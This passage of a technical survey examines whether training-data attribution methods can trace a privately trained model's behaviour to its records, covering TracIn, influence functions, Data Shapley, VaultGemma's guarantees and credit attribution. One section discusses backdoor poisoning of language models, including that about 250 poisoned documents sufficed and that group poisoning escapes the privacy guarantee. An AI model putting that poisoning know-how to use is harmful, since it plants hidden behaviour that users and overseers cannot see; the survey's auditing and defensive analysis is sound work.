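Clipping may make a bad record easier to spot. With a clipping limit of 3, the toy model settles at 3 instead of 4. The squared gradients of the records 1, 2, 3 and 10 are then 4, 1, 0 and 49, compared with 9, 4, 1 and 36 in the unclipped model. The 10 stands out more because the clipped model fits it worse, but it has less effect on the model, since removing it now lowers the model by 1 instead of 2. Fu and colleagues define the score using the record's full gradient, even though private training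 uses only the clipped one. A high score therefore shows that the model fits a record badly, but the record may have had little effect on the model.

This distinction matters more because they write that they trained the model on correct data and altered the labels afterwards. Garima and colleagues also began with a model trained on correct labels, but they used it to choose plausible wrong labels and then trained on those. If the private model never trained on the wrong labels, the test shows that the model can be used to identify bad records, which would help a developer clean a dataset. It doesn't show that an auditor could trace a model's misbehavior to the records that caused it.

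Privacy makes wrong labels harder to find with some kinds of score. *Data value estimation on private gradients* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies scores that average a contributor's effect over k training passes, each with the contributors in a different random order. The contributors reveal only noisy gradients, k times each, so the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to k to keep the same privacy guarantee. In the cases analyzed, the loss roughly squares the noise, so the variance of each measured effect grows with k². Averaging over k passes divides that variance by k, so the variance of the final estimate still grows in proportion to k, and more passes make the estimate worse. In the experiments, this method found mislabeled data little better than random guessing, but blending each noisy gradient with the average of the earlier ones improved the results. TracIn avoids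 the problem because whoever holds a record can compute its exact gradient at each checkpoint and needs no further noisy releases.

### Scoring one record without exposing the others

The privacy guarantee of DP-SGD covers every checkpoint of the training run, not just the finished model. TracIn needs only the checkpoints, the record being scored and the case being explained. Fu and colleagues point out that the score is therefore calculated from output that is already private, and by a theorem of Dwork and colleagues, such a calculation can't weaken anyone else's protection. A photographer could learn how one of her own pictures scored without learning more about the other pictures than the checkpoints already allow, provided the case being explained is public or her own. This argument doesn't cover publishing everyone's scores, because each score also depends on a private record.

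This gives outside auditors more access. A developer could give them the checkpoints of a privately trained model, and they could score any records they hold without seeing the training data. But they couldn't tell from the scores whether a record was used in training. Garima and colleagues note that the formula also works for records outside the training set, where it estimates the influence they would have had if included. A writer's book could therefore get a high score even if the model wasn't trained on it.

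The in-run Shapley score needs a small change first, because its correction uses the raw gradients of the whole batch. Fu and colleagues replace the sum of those gradients with the difference between consecutive checkpoints, which contains the same information after clipping and noise. The curvature in the formula is not a problem, because it comes from the case being explained. This version needs a checkpoint from every step unless the auditor knows before training which case to explain. Fu and colleagues suggest that the extra noise in the correction makes the ranking worse. That might explain why the Shapley score's overlap was lower than TracIn's, although the overlap was lowest where there was least noise.

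Influence functions don't have this advantage, because they use the average curvature of the loss over the training data, which the checkpoints don't contain. For example, if a model predicts y as θx, the curvature of the loss on one record is x². If three records have x = 1 and a fourth has x = 10, the average curvature is 25.75. Without the fourth record it is 1. Someone who holds one of the ordinary records can work out both gradients in the influence formula, so they can calculate the curvature from the score and tell whether the fourth record is there. The noise in DP-SGD doesn't prevent this, because the curvature is calculated afresh from the raw data. SOURCE, which Fu and colleagues describe as much better than TracIn, has the same problem, because it divides the training run into segments and uses the average curvature in each. They suggest using the curvature of public data instead,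 but whether that would be accurate enough for unusual records is an open question.

An inside auditor who keeps the results in-house can use any of these methods. For everyone else, TracIn requires the developer to release the checkpoints. Standard privacy accounting already assumes that the checkpoints are released, so releasing them doesn't raise the stated ε, but the developer loses the chance to state a lower one. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) describes settings where keeping the checkpoints secret gives a significantly stronger guarantee for the same noise. The benefit for neural networks is less clear. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a worst-case loss function for which the final model leaks as much as all the checkpoints together, so secrecy isn't guaranteed to help.

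### Larger models

No test of attribution on a larger privately trained model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The largest such model tested is still the one Rust and Søgaard used in 2023, which was more than 400 times the size of this image classifier. They measured how evenly influence was spread across the training records but did not measure whether the scores identified the right ones.

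Results from the small classifier may not apply to language models, where private training can prevent a model from learning a rare fact. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that a fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it. Under stricter privacy, the models failed to learn even facts that were repeated much more often. A useful attribution test for such models would have to plant the same fact in many records and check whether the scores identify all of those records.

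## VaultGemma: what can be traced in a language model trained with differential privacy

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, would be a natural candidate for such a test. It has about a billion parameters and was then the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee covers all the text in its main training run, whereas Rust and Søgaard's covered only their fine-tuning data. Anyone can download the model and inspect its parameters, but outside auditors can't score the training records because Google has not released them.

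Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma scored 11 percent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40 percent for Gemma 3. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the scores were 39 and 61 percent. Gemma 3 is a later generation with a better training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models did five years earlier.

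### What the guarantee covers

VaultGemma's ε is at most 2 and its δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. This guarantee protects individual records, each a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a record may contain a fragment of one person's writing or a mixture of several people's. Google also drew more heavily on its better sources, so the same document could appear in the training data up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate record.

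Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in Google's announcement *VaultGemma* that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model has essentially not learned it, and its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it. They add that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better when a developer can tell which data belongs to which user.

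The earlier limits on detection apply to an auditor who wants to know whether the training data included a particular sequence. With ε = 2, a membership test with a 5 percent false alarm rate can detect at most 37 percent of the sequences that were in the training data.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google also tested whether VaultGemma could reproduce its training data. They took about a million samples from that data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted a sample as memorized if the continuation matched exactly or differed by no more than 10 percent. They found no memorized samples for VaultGemma, although they found some for every non-private Gemma model they tested.

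### Text that appears many times

A random sample contains mostly text that appears once or a few times, which the guarantee protects best. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested text more likely to have been memorized. They used about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly. Llama 3.2 1B, a non-private model of the same size from Meta, completed 10.7 percent, and Gemma 2 2B, which is larger but closer to VaultGemma in its training data, completed 10.9 percent. With five attempts at each passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8 percent.

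Neither result contradicts the guarantee, which applies to one sequence at a time. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur hundreds of times in Google's much larger collection.

Diwan and colleagues couldn't check whether the passages were in Google's training data, but some completions are strong evidence that they were. In one example, the model was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 seemingly random characters computed from a file, and produced the second half. The chance of guessing 20 such characters is less than one in 10²⁴, so the training data almost certainly contained this hash, probably many times. An outside auditor can infer this from the model alone, but can't tell which documents the hash came from.

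The search for personal information produced weaker evidence. Of 200 prompts asking the model for the contact details of people with common names, two produced answers that matched real people. With names that common, a model could produce a match by combining familiar patterns.

Some of what a model trained with differential privacy produces may have no source. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles and then asked it to write articles from their titles. The articles included 124 about AI, mostly on topics newer than the model's original training data. For these, an automatic checker rated 32.9 percent of the model's claims correct before fine-tuning, 37.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 percent after private fine-tuning with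 ε = 16, and 31.6 percent with ε = 8.

Human reviewers found a larger difference. In the articles that the checker had rated more highly, they found support in the original Wikipedia article for 54 percent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 percent of the private model's. The researchers attribute the difference to privacy noise spreading the model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The private models also tended to repeat the same false statements, which could make an invented claim look like something the model had learned. An attribution method would return a ranked list of records for such a claim even if none of them contained it.

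### How the guarantee weakens for groups

To extend the guarantee from one record to a group of k, remove the records one at a time. This gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ, each with one record fewer than the last, and the definition applies to every link. Two links give

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε)δ

and after k links the result is

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))δ

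The last bracket has k terms, none larger than e^((k−1)ε). The guarantee for a group of k records therefore replaces ε with kε and δ with k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. The table applies this to VaultGemma. The last column gives the highest possible detection rate for a test of whether the whole group was in the training data, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Sequences in the group | ε | δ | Highest possible detection rate |
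|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 37% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 98% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.07 | over 99.9999% |
| 250 | 500 | above 1 | no limit |

For ten sequences, the guarantee is nearly empty, since it ensures only that the test misses about two groups in a billion. From twelve sequences on, it is void, because the formula gives a δ above 1 and δ is a probability. For 250 sequences, the formula gives a number with more than 200 digits.

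An auditor may still be unable to trace ten sequences, because the formula has to hold for every procedure with the same ε and δ, including ones that leak far more about groups than DP-SGD does. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets tighter bounds by analyzing how much the whole group can affect each training step.

VaultGemma's published settings allow a rough estimate along these lines. It trained for T = 100,000 steps, each on about 518,000 of roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so a given sequence had a probability γ of about 0.00004 of being in any one batch. The noise multiplier σ was 0.61. Suppose k sequences all pull the model in the same direction as hard as clipping allows. A standard approximation for DP-SGD then gives the group's influence on the bell-curve scale μ that Panda and colleagues use:

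μ ≈ kγ · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) ≈ 0.047k

With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the best test would detect about 5.5 percent of single sequences, hardly better than flagging at random. It would detect about 12 percent of groups of ten, three-quarters of groups of fifty and practically all groups of 250. The official figures are much weaker for small groups because they have to cover extremely rare training runs that reveal a lot. The estimate describes typical runs and isn't a guarantee. Under both calculations, though, a few hundred coordinated sequences can leave a clear trace.

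### A defense against one bad record

Capping each record's influence can make an auditor's job easier. Suppose that without a certain malicious sequence, training would have a one in a million chance of producing a model with some dangerous behavior. If ε = 2, adding the sequence can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million. This limit holds whatever the sequence contains, even if nobody finds it. Data filters can't provide the same guarantee because they have to detect a bad record to stop it. An auditor who sees the behavior in a private model can practically rule out a single planted sequence as the cause and look for a group of sequences instead.

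The same reasoning can certify individual predictions, as the 2026 paper on backdoors does for small image classifiers. A developer trains many private models on the same data and takes a majority vote. Suppose 99 percent of the possible models would answer "yes" and ε is 2. One added record can raise the share answering "no" to at most 7.4 percent, so the majority answer stays "yes". Two added records could raise it to as much as 55 percent, so the simple formula no longer certifies the answer. The paper's tighter analysis can certify against larger groups, and its method also adds noise to the test image to protect against small triggers. However, estimating the vote requires training many models, and training VaultGemma once used 2,048 of Google's specialized chips.

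The protection weakens as the group of sequences grows. In the example of the dangerous behavior, five sequences could raise its chance from one in a million to about 2 percent, and with seven the formula sets no limit.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the model, but a group of records can still move it a long way. In the toy model with a clipping limit of 3 and no noise, a single record of ten million has no more effect than a record of 10. If two contributors each submit ten million alongside the 1, 2 and 3, the model settles at 4. If four contributors do, they outnumber the other three and pull the model to within 3 of ten million.

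A group can plant a backdoor in a language model by poisoning a small share of its training data, because ordinary text rarely contains the trigger and so does little to counteract the planted behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't make the attack less effective, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training tokens.

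The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so in VaultGemma's format most would span two or three sequences, and 250 of them would make a group of at least 500 records. No useful guarantee covers a group that large. That doesn't show the attack would work, because Souly and colleagues trained their models without differential privacy, and clipping and noise might raise the number of documents an attacker needs.

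### When the group has a good cause

People may also coordinate their data for reasons an auditor would support. Gig workers or customers could agree to change what they submit to a platform so that its model treats them better. *Crowding Out The Noise* (Solanki, Bhange et al., 2025) studies how large such a group has to be to succeed when the company trains with DP-SGD. The paper calls the smallest sufficient share of the training data the critical mass.

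The theorem gives a minimum level of success for a group that can adapt its data at every training step. This minimum falls as the noise increases. But a group can do better than the minimum, so the theorem alone doesn't prove that noise hurts the group, and the experiments matter more. In the experiments, the group added a signal, such as a faint pattern in photographs, to its share of the training data and gave all of those records the same label. It succeeded if the trained model gave that label to new cases with the signal. Stricter privacy raised the critical mass for handwritten digits, photographs and bank customers' records.

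Solanki and colleagues conclude that a company can't use differential privacy to shut out organized groups without making its model uncompetitive. Their results for photographs support this: the best private model was 73 percent accurate at ε = 15 and 57 percent at ε = 1, compared with 86 percent without privacy. On the bank data, though, accuracy with the tightest clipping was 83 percent at both values of ε, slightly better than without privacy. A bank could therefore have made collective action harder without losing accuracy. Solanki and colleagues found no evidence of companies doing this on purpose.

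They also suggest that differential privacy could encourage people to join such a group, because it hides each member's contribution. The same protection would cover a poisoner who recruits helpers or opens many accounts. An auditor might be able to show that a group had changed the model, but not that any one member's data had made a difference.

### Which questions concern one record

Even without privacy protection, auditors can mistake the influence of a group of similar records for that of a single record. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* using news articles, which other outlets often republish with small changes. They fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and set a membership test to wrongly flag 1 percent of articles when neither the article nor any near-copy was in the training data. When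 the article was absent but a near-copy was present, the test wrongly flagged the article 99.7 percent of the time. Removing the closest copies and retraining didn't solve the problem, because looser copies remained and had nearly the same effect.

The test was reliable for the broader question of whether the model had trained on near-copies of an article. Given one case in which it had and one in which it hadn't, the scores put the two in the right order 98 percent of the time. In an experiment with Wikipedia text, an auditor who knew that near-copies were present could also detect the extra effect of the exact passage. Differential privacy would limit that extra effect, but it would limit the combined effect of the copies much less.

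An auditor may want to know whether VaultGemma trained on a particular private letter, or whether a particular web page caused one of its answers. If the letter or page fits into one training sequence and appears nowhere else, it is a single record, and an outside auditor can expect almost no evidence either way. An inside auditor can look up the letter in the training data, but would struggle to show that it changed the model.

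Questions about a newspaper's archive, a widely repeated falsehood, a bias or a coordinated backdoor concern groups of sequences, and a private model can still contain clear evidence about them. A writer who suspects that a company trained on her novel is also asking about a group, because a novel of 100,000 words comes to roughly 130 sequences. By the rough estimate above, 130 sequences that all pulled the model in the same direction would be easy to detect. The chapters of a novel pull in many different directions, so the real trace would be fainter.

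To measure the effect of a group of records, an inside auditor has to decide which records belong together before removing them or adding up their scores. This is easy when the records come from one book and much harder when a poisoner has spread them over many accounts.

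## Publishing attribution scores without exposing the records

An auditor who traces a model's behavior to training records usually has to report them to someone, and the report can expose the people in the data. The simplest report lists the records that most influenced a prediction, so anyone who receives it knows for certain that the model trained on them. A report of scores alone reveals less, but even a single score depends on other people's data and can reveal something about it. Differential privacy can limit this leak by adding noise, but for most attribution methods the necessary noise is larger than the scores.

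### Explanations that show the records

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) measured the leak from lists of influential training records several years before most other work on the problem. It assumes a service that answers each query with a prediction and the k training records with the largest leave-one-out effects on that prediction. Querying the service with a record from the training data often returns that same record, because training on a record tends to affect the model's prediction for it.

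They trained simple classifiers, mostly on 1,800 to 2,000 records each, and found the exact leave-one-out effects by retraining. They then queried each model with each of its training records. The table shows how many records appeared in their own explanations.

| Records returned per query | Census records | Hospital records | Pictures of dogs and fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33% | 16% |
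| 5 | 21% | 63% | 24% |
| 10 | 28% | 75% | 28% |

Unlike ordinary membership inference, this test can't produce false positives, because the service returns only training records. However, a record the service doesn't return may still be in the training data.

Unusual records were often easier to expose. With five records per answer, 84 percent of the pictures that showed birds were exposed, compared with 24 percent of all pictures. In the hospital data, the records of every child under 10 were exposed, though each run included only about four such children. In the census data, however, Black people's records were exposed less often than average, and those of people under 20 almost never were. Shokri and colleagues suggest that age predicted income so well for young people that the model didn't have to rely on particular examples.

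An attacker can also start without any records. Random queries work badly, because a few odd records, such as mislabeled ones, influence the predictions for almost everything. Shokri and colleagues designed an attack that uses the influence values as well as the returned records. After each discovery, it sends a query that the known records would not influence. Each discovery uses up one dimension of the space of possible queries, so the number of features in a record limits how many records the attack can find. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 pictures, which had 2,048 features each, but only about 92 and 81 of the 2,000 census and hospital records, which had 104 and 127 features. The method depends on the simple mathematical form of these classifiers, so the numbers don't carry over to large neural networks.

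Recent reviews have added little evidence on influence scores. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls influence functions a direct breach of privacy when they display training records. In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) compared 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Only one attack used influence scores, and it needed access to the model and its training process. They recommend restricting what auditors with this kind of access can do. That would guard against a careless or dishonest inside auditor, but it could also take away the checkpoints and records that an honest one needs.

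*Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates an attack on the scores that a data marketplace sends to its contributors, a kind of attack the 25 studies don't include. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a medical marketplace holds a certain patient's record. The attacker submits a copy of the record and requests its score. If the original is already there, the two copies share the credit and the score is lower. Given one record that was in the data and one that wasn't, the attack correctly identified which was which up to 77 percent of the time, although in many settings it did little better than chance. The paper presents the attack as a proof of concept, and a better one might be more accurate.

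### Why noise overwhelms influence scores

Differential privacy hides such differences by adding noise in proportion to the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the score. Fu and colleagues explain why sensitivity has no useful limit for influence functions. The formula divides a record's gradient by the curvature in each direction, so a gradient of 1 stays 1 where the curvature is 1 but becomes 1,000 where the curvature is 0.001.

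A neural network's loss is nearly flat in many directions. Fu and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and found that most of the loss's curvatures lay between −0.01 and 0.01. They then scored 100 training images for their influence on one test case. Most scores were close to zero, but a few were enormous. The paper illustrates the gap with magnitudes of 10 and 0.00001, which differ by a factor of a million. The noise added for privacy has to be large enough to mask the largest score that could occur, but the ranking of most records depends on tiny differences.

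The usual way to stabilize the calculation is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With negative curvatures, this can make the problem worse. Adding 0.0101 to a curvature of −0.01 leaves 0.0001, so the formula multiplies the gradient by 10,000 instead of 100. Damping guarantees a limit on this multiplier only if λ exceeds the size of the most negative curvature, which depends on the data.

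Some methods replace the curvature with a substitute that is never negative, so with damping the formula multiplies a gradient by at most 1/λ. But the values of λ that preserve useful information about curvature are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, which puts this limit between 10 and 1,000. Enough noise to cover such a factor would hide almost all the real scores. A much larger λ would need less noise, but it would also make differences in curvature matter so little that the scores would be little more than a comparison of gradients.

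Clipping the scores directly limits how much one record can change them, but either the clipping or the added noise can hide the records an auditor is looking for. Suppose that most scores are within 0.05 of zero and two suspicious records score 1 and 10. If the auditor clips every score to between −0.05 and 0.05, both outliers become 0.05 and cannot be distinguished from the highest ordinary scores. A changed record could still move a score from one end of that range to the other, so ε = 1 requires Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is larger than any clipped score. If the auditor clips at 10 instead, the outliers keep their values, but the noise grows to about 28 and hides both.

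Fu and colleagues tested a version that clips the vectors in the formula rather than the finished scores. Even with tight clipping, the estimated sensitivity was larger than the average score. Noise does less harm in DP-SGD, which adds it to a sum over a batch, where hundreds of records contribute to the signal. An influence score concerns one record, so it has no signal from other records to help outweigh the noise.

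### The same problem with Data Shapley

The original form of Data Shapley retrains the model on many subsets of the data and averages the results, without using curvature. Fu and colleagues tested how far a single record could move these scores, using a small network and a small collection of handwritten digits. They changed the label of one training image, recalculated the scores and divided the largest change in any score by the average size of a score.

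A ratio above 1 means that changing one record can move someone's score by more than the size of a typical score. The table's last column converts each ratio into the standard deviation of the Laplace noise for a single score at ε = 1.

| How the method chooses subsets | Sensitivity ÷ average score | Noise ÷ average score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | over 100 | over 141 |
| At random, after drawing a size | 4.9 | 7.0 |
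| By adding records in random order, stopping early | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| By adding records in random order | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| At random, all of one size | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Even in the best case, the noise is larger than the average score. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the average score would require an ε of about 14 for the last row and 65 for the row above it. Even ε = 8 guarantees little protection, as shown in the first table in the section on Rust and Søgaard's theorem.

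The ratios are rough. The true sensitivity could be higher, because Fu and colleagues changed only one label in one dataset. But some of the measured change may come from the random choice of subsets rather than the new label. This is especially likely in the first row, since choosing subsets entirely at random is known to give unstable scores. The last row probably looks best because it can avoid very small subsets, where adding one record can change a model's accuracy a lot. However, averaging over one size of subset no longer gives the Shapley value.

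Averaging over more subsets doesn't solve the problem, because each record appears in about half of them. In a Shapley calculation with 1,000 subsets, changing one record can alter about 500 results, whereas changing one person's answer in an ordinary average of 1,000 people alters only one. A developer could limit how often each record appears, but would then have fewer subsets from which to estimate the other records' scores.

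### Each new score adds to the cost

These figures are each for a single score. Developers usually set a privacy budget, a total ε for everything they release, and each new score uses up part of it. Suppose an auditor wants a score for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images within a total ε of 1. If the total is the sum of the scores' ε values, each score needs 50,000 times as much noise as it would if released alone. With Gaussian noise and more careful accounting, the factor is closer to the square root of 50,000, or about 224. Scores for a second test case would use additional ε.

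The auditor can't avoid the noise by repeating a query. Averaging 100 independent answers would cut it to a tenth, but an attacker could do the same, so every answer has to count against the privacy budget.

*CHRONOS* (2026), a design for a data marketplace, adds so much noise to the attribution scores it sends to sellers that little information is left. The scores range from 0 to 0.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. A seller would have to average 400 independent releases just to reduce that standard deviation to 0.2, the width of the whole range. The paper acknowledges that sellers receive mostly noise and handles payments separately.

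Adding less noise may keep the scores useful but fail to protect the records. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (2024) tested adding modest noise, rounding scores to fewer distinct values and reducing the number of dimensions. There was a trade-off between leakage and ranking quality, and none of the three methods reliably made scores calculated with a record indistinguishable from scores calculated without it.

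### Telling owners only their own score

A marketplace can add less noise if it tells each contributor only the score of her own record. The score she receives then has to protect only the other contributors' data, on which it also depends. Joint differential privacy formalizes this by requiring that, for each contributor, everything the others receive, taken together, barely depends on her record.

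This lets an owner calculate the TracIn scores discussed earlier from privately trained checkpoints without adding more noise. It doesn't help with influence functions or the original Data Shapley, because another person's record can still change an owner's score greatly.

A data owner can use her scores to check how her data affected a model. The scores are much less useful to an auditor looking for a planted record, who has to compare them across contributors. The auditor could ask contributors to share their scores, and joint differential privacy would still protect anyone who refused, but a poisoner would presumably refuse. A poisoner could also use the scores to learn which planted records worked best.

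The case being explained may need protection as well. In the toy model from the first section, the record 10 received a TracIn score of −1.8 at the final checkpoint, calculated as 0.1 × (4 − 10) × (4 − q). The owner of that record knows everything in this formula except q, the true value of the new case, and can work out that q is 1. A score from a larger model reveals only one number about a much longer gradient, but a hospital explaining a diagnosis might not want to reveal even that. Fu and colleagues suggest combining encrypted computation with differential privacy for such cases, but do not specify a design.

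### Scores that depend only on near neighbors

Wang and colleagues reduced the sensitivity itself by scoring records for a much simpler model. A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new case from the training records most similar to it. In the usual version, the K closest records vote, and a fast formula gives their exact Shapley values. But adding one record can push another out of the K closest. In a very small dataset with two possible labels, this can change a score by at least 0.25, while typical scores in a dataset of 2,000 records are around 0.0005. Because differential privacy has to cover every possible dataset, the noise would have to be scaled to the 0.25 change, making it far larger than a typical score.

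Their alternative, threshold k-nearest-neighbor Shapley, lets every record within a fixed distance vote. Whether a record counts as a neighbor then doesn't depend on any other record. To score a record for one test case, the formula needs only three facts about the rest of the data:

- how many records there are;
- how many are within the distance;
- how many of those have the correct label.

Adding or removing a record changes each count by at most 1, so the sensitivity of the three together is √3, however large the dataset. The marketplace adds noise to the counts and calculates the scores from the noisy counts.

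For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the standard formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 7.5 for each count. Suppose a test case has 1,000 neighbors, 900 of them with the correct label. Adding a correctly labeled record raises the share of correct votes by 0.0001, and adding a wrongly labeled one lowers it by 0.0009. If noise changes the counts to 1,007 and 893, the two effects are still about 0.0001 and −0.0009. The Shapley value also averages such effects over smaller groups, but they can all be calculated from the same noisy counts. With only ten neighbors, the same amount of noise could make the counts meaningless. Records in sparse regions are therefore the hardest to score, and those may be the unusual ones an auditor cares about.

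Wang and colleagues gave 10 percent of the records wrong labels and checked whether these received lower scores than the others. The table shows how often a wrongly labeled record scored lower than a correctly labeled one for the three datasets in the paper's main comparison. Random scores would achieve 50 percent.

| Dataset | Threshold method, no privacy | Threshold method, ε = 0.1 | Usual K-neighbor method, ε = 0.1 |
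|---|---|---|---|
| 2dPlanes | 92% | 88% | 49% |
| Phoneme | 83% | 82% | 50% |
| CPU | 95% | 93% | 49% |

A slower version of the usual method, which calculates scores from random samples of the data, reached 69 to 88 percent at the same ε. The membership attack described above fell to about 50 percent against the private threshold scores. Contributors gain nothing by pooling their scores, because the marketplace uses the same noisy counts for everyone. If it added separate noise for each contributor, a group could average the noise away.

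The experiment ranks all the records together, but the privacy guarantee covers only telling each owner her own score, not publishing the ranking. The marketplace operator could rank the records privately, but the operator already sees all the data and could use exact scores. The noise therefore helps contributors who want a reliable score more than it helps someone investigating the whole dataset.

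The scores also describe a nearest-neighbor classifier, not the model under investigation. Each record would get the same score for two neural networks trained on the same data, even if only one had learned a dangerous behavior. The method can find poor data, but it can't show that a record caused a particular failure. It also needs a clean set of test cases, an operator whom contributors trust with their records and, for images or text, a public model that converts them into lists of numbers.

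### Curvature from public data

An auditor could keep using influence functions by calculating the curvature from public data, as Fu and colleagues suggest. If the model is differentially private and the case being explained is public, the owner of a training record could then score it without adding noise, as with TracIn. This would hold even if a nearly flat direction made the score very large.

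Unlike TracIn, this method requires only the finished model. VaultGemma's parameters are public, so an outside auditor could in principle score any text using curvature calculated from public text. As with TracIn, a high score wouldn't show that Google had trained the model on the scored text.

Public data may have the wrong curvature. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 25 and 1 on the private data but 1 and 1 on the public data. Record A has a gradient of 2 for the first parameter, record B has a gradient of 1 for the second, and the test case is equally sensitive to both parameters. With the private curvature, the sizes of the influence scores are 2/25, or 0.08, for A and 1 for B. With the public curvature they are 2 and 1, so the auditor would wrongly suspect A instead of B.

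None of these designs allows an auditor to publish scores for the whole training set, and Fu and colleagues know of no efficient way to do so privately. An inside auditor can calculate exact scores and publish only the conclusion. But if the conclusion identifies a record, it reveals that the record was in the training data. Differential privacy is supposed to hide this unless the developer has exempted that record from the guarantee.

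## Private training that names the records it relies on

In *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024) propose learning algorithms that output a model together with a list of credited records. The model may depend heavily on those records, whose owners have given permission, perhaps in return for payment. Every other record keeps a guarantee much like differential privacy. Livni and colleagues had copyright in mind, but many auditors would also like a short list of the records that shaped a model.

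Their principle is that someone who doesn't credit a work should have been able to produce the same result without seeing it. Resemblance alone doesn't call for credit. They quote a US Supreme Court opinion in which two poets compose identical poems without knowing of each other, and both poems count as original.

### The definitions

Let M(S) be the learner's output on a dataset S, which consists of a model and a list R of credited records. The learner is an (ε, δ)-counterfactual credit attributor if, for every dataset S and every record z in it, either the learner always credits z or

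Pr[M(S) ∈ E | z ∉ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S∖z) ∈ E] + δ

for every set E of possible outputs, and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The left side covers only the training runs that leave z off the list. The right side covers runs on the data without z. In words, whenever the learner doesn't credit a record, its output must look almost as if the record had never been there.

Let k be the maximum number of records the list can hold. If k = 0, the condition z ∉ R is always true, so the definition reduces to ordinary add/remove differential privacy. A learner that credits every record meets the definition automatically, so the guarantee is useful only when the list is short.

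An older approach, learning with public data, fixes the exempt records before training starts. The learner can use the public records freely but must satisfy differential privacy for the private ones. Suppose the owner of the 10 in the toy model from the first section agrees to make it public. The curator still clips the other three records to the range 0 to 5 but uses the 10 as it is, so the mean is 4 instead of 2.75. The noise needed for ε = 1 stays the same, because replacing one private record still changes the mean by at most 1.25.

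Livni and colleagues also define a stricter hybrid, in which the learner picks the k records itself but the choice must also satisfy differential privacy. When k = 0, both this version and the public-data version again reduce to ordinary differential privacy.

| Version | When the exempt records are chosen | Does the choice protect individual records? |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Before training | Yes, it doesn't depend on the private records |
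| Credit attribution | During training | Not necessarily |
| Private selection | During training | Yes, with differential privacy |

### A learner that credits two records

Suppose the records 1, 2 and 3 are labeled "no", and 10 and 12 are labeled "yes". A learner puts a cutoff halfway between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", and names those two records as the ones it relied on. It outputs the cutoff 6.5 and the list {3, 10}. Removing any or all of 1, 2 and 12 changes neither the cutoff nor the list. Removing 10 moves the cutoff to 7.5 and replaces 10 with 12 on the list. The learner therefore satisfies the definition with ε and δ both zero, without adding any noise.

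This is the simplest case of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap and depends only on the records at the edges of that gap. It is also an example of stable sample compression, in which a few records are enough to rebuild the model and adding back any of the others makes no difference. Livni and colleagues point out that every such scheme meets their definition and guarantees more than it requires, because the uncredited records have no effect even as a group.

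An auditor who knows how this learner works can tell from the list that the 1, the 2 and the 12 didn't affect the cutoff. The auditor can also check the cutoff without seeing those three records, since the 3 and the 10 alone give 6.5. That would be valuable to an outside auditor, although she would have to take the developer's word that the 3 and the 10 were in the training data.

With ε above zero, the conclusion is weaker, because each uncredited record can have had a limited effect and several together a larger one.

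A credited record may not have had a large effect, because the definition requires credit for influential records but allows it for irrelevant ones too. The credits also apply to the model as a whole, not to particular behaviors, so an auditor investigating one bad answer still has to work out which of the k records, if any, was responsible.

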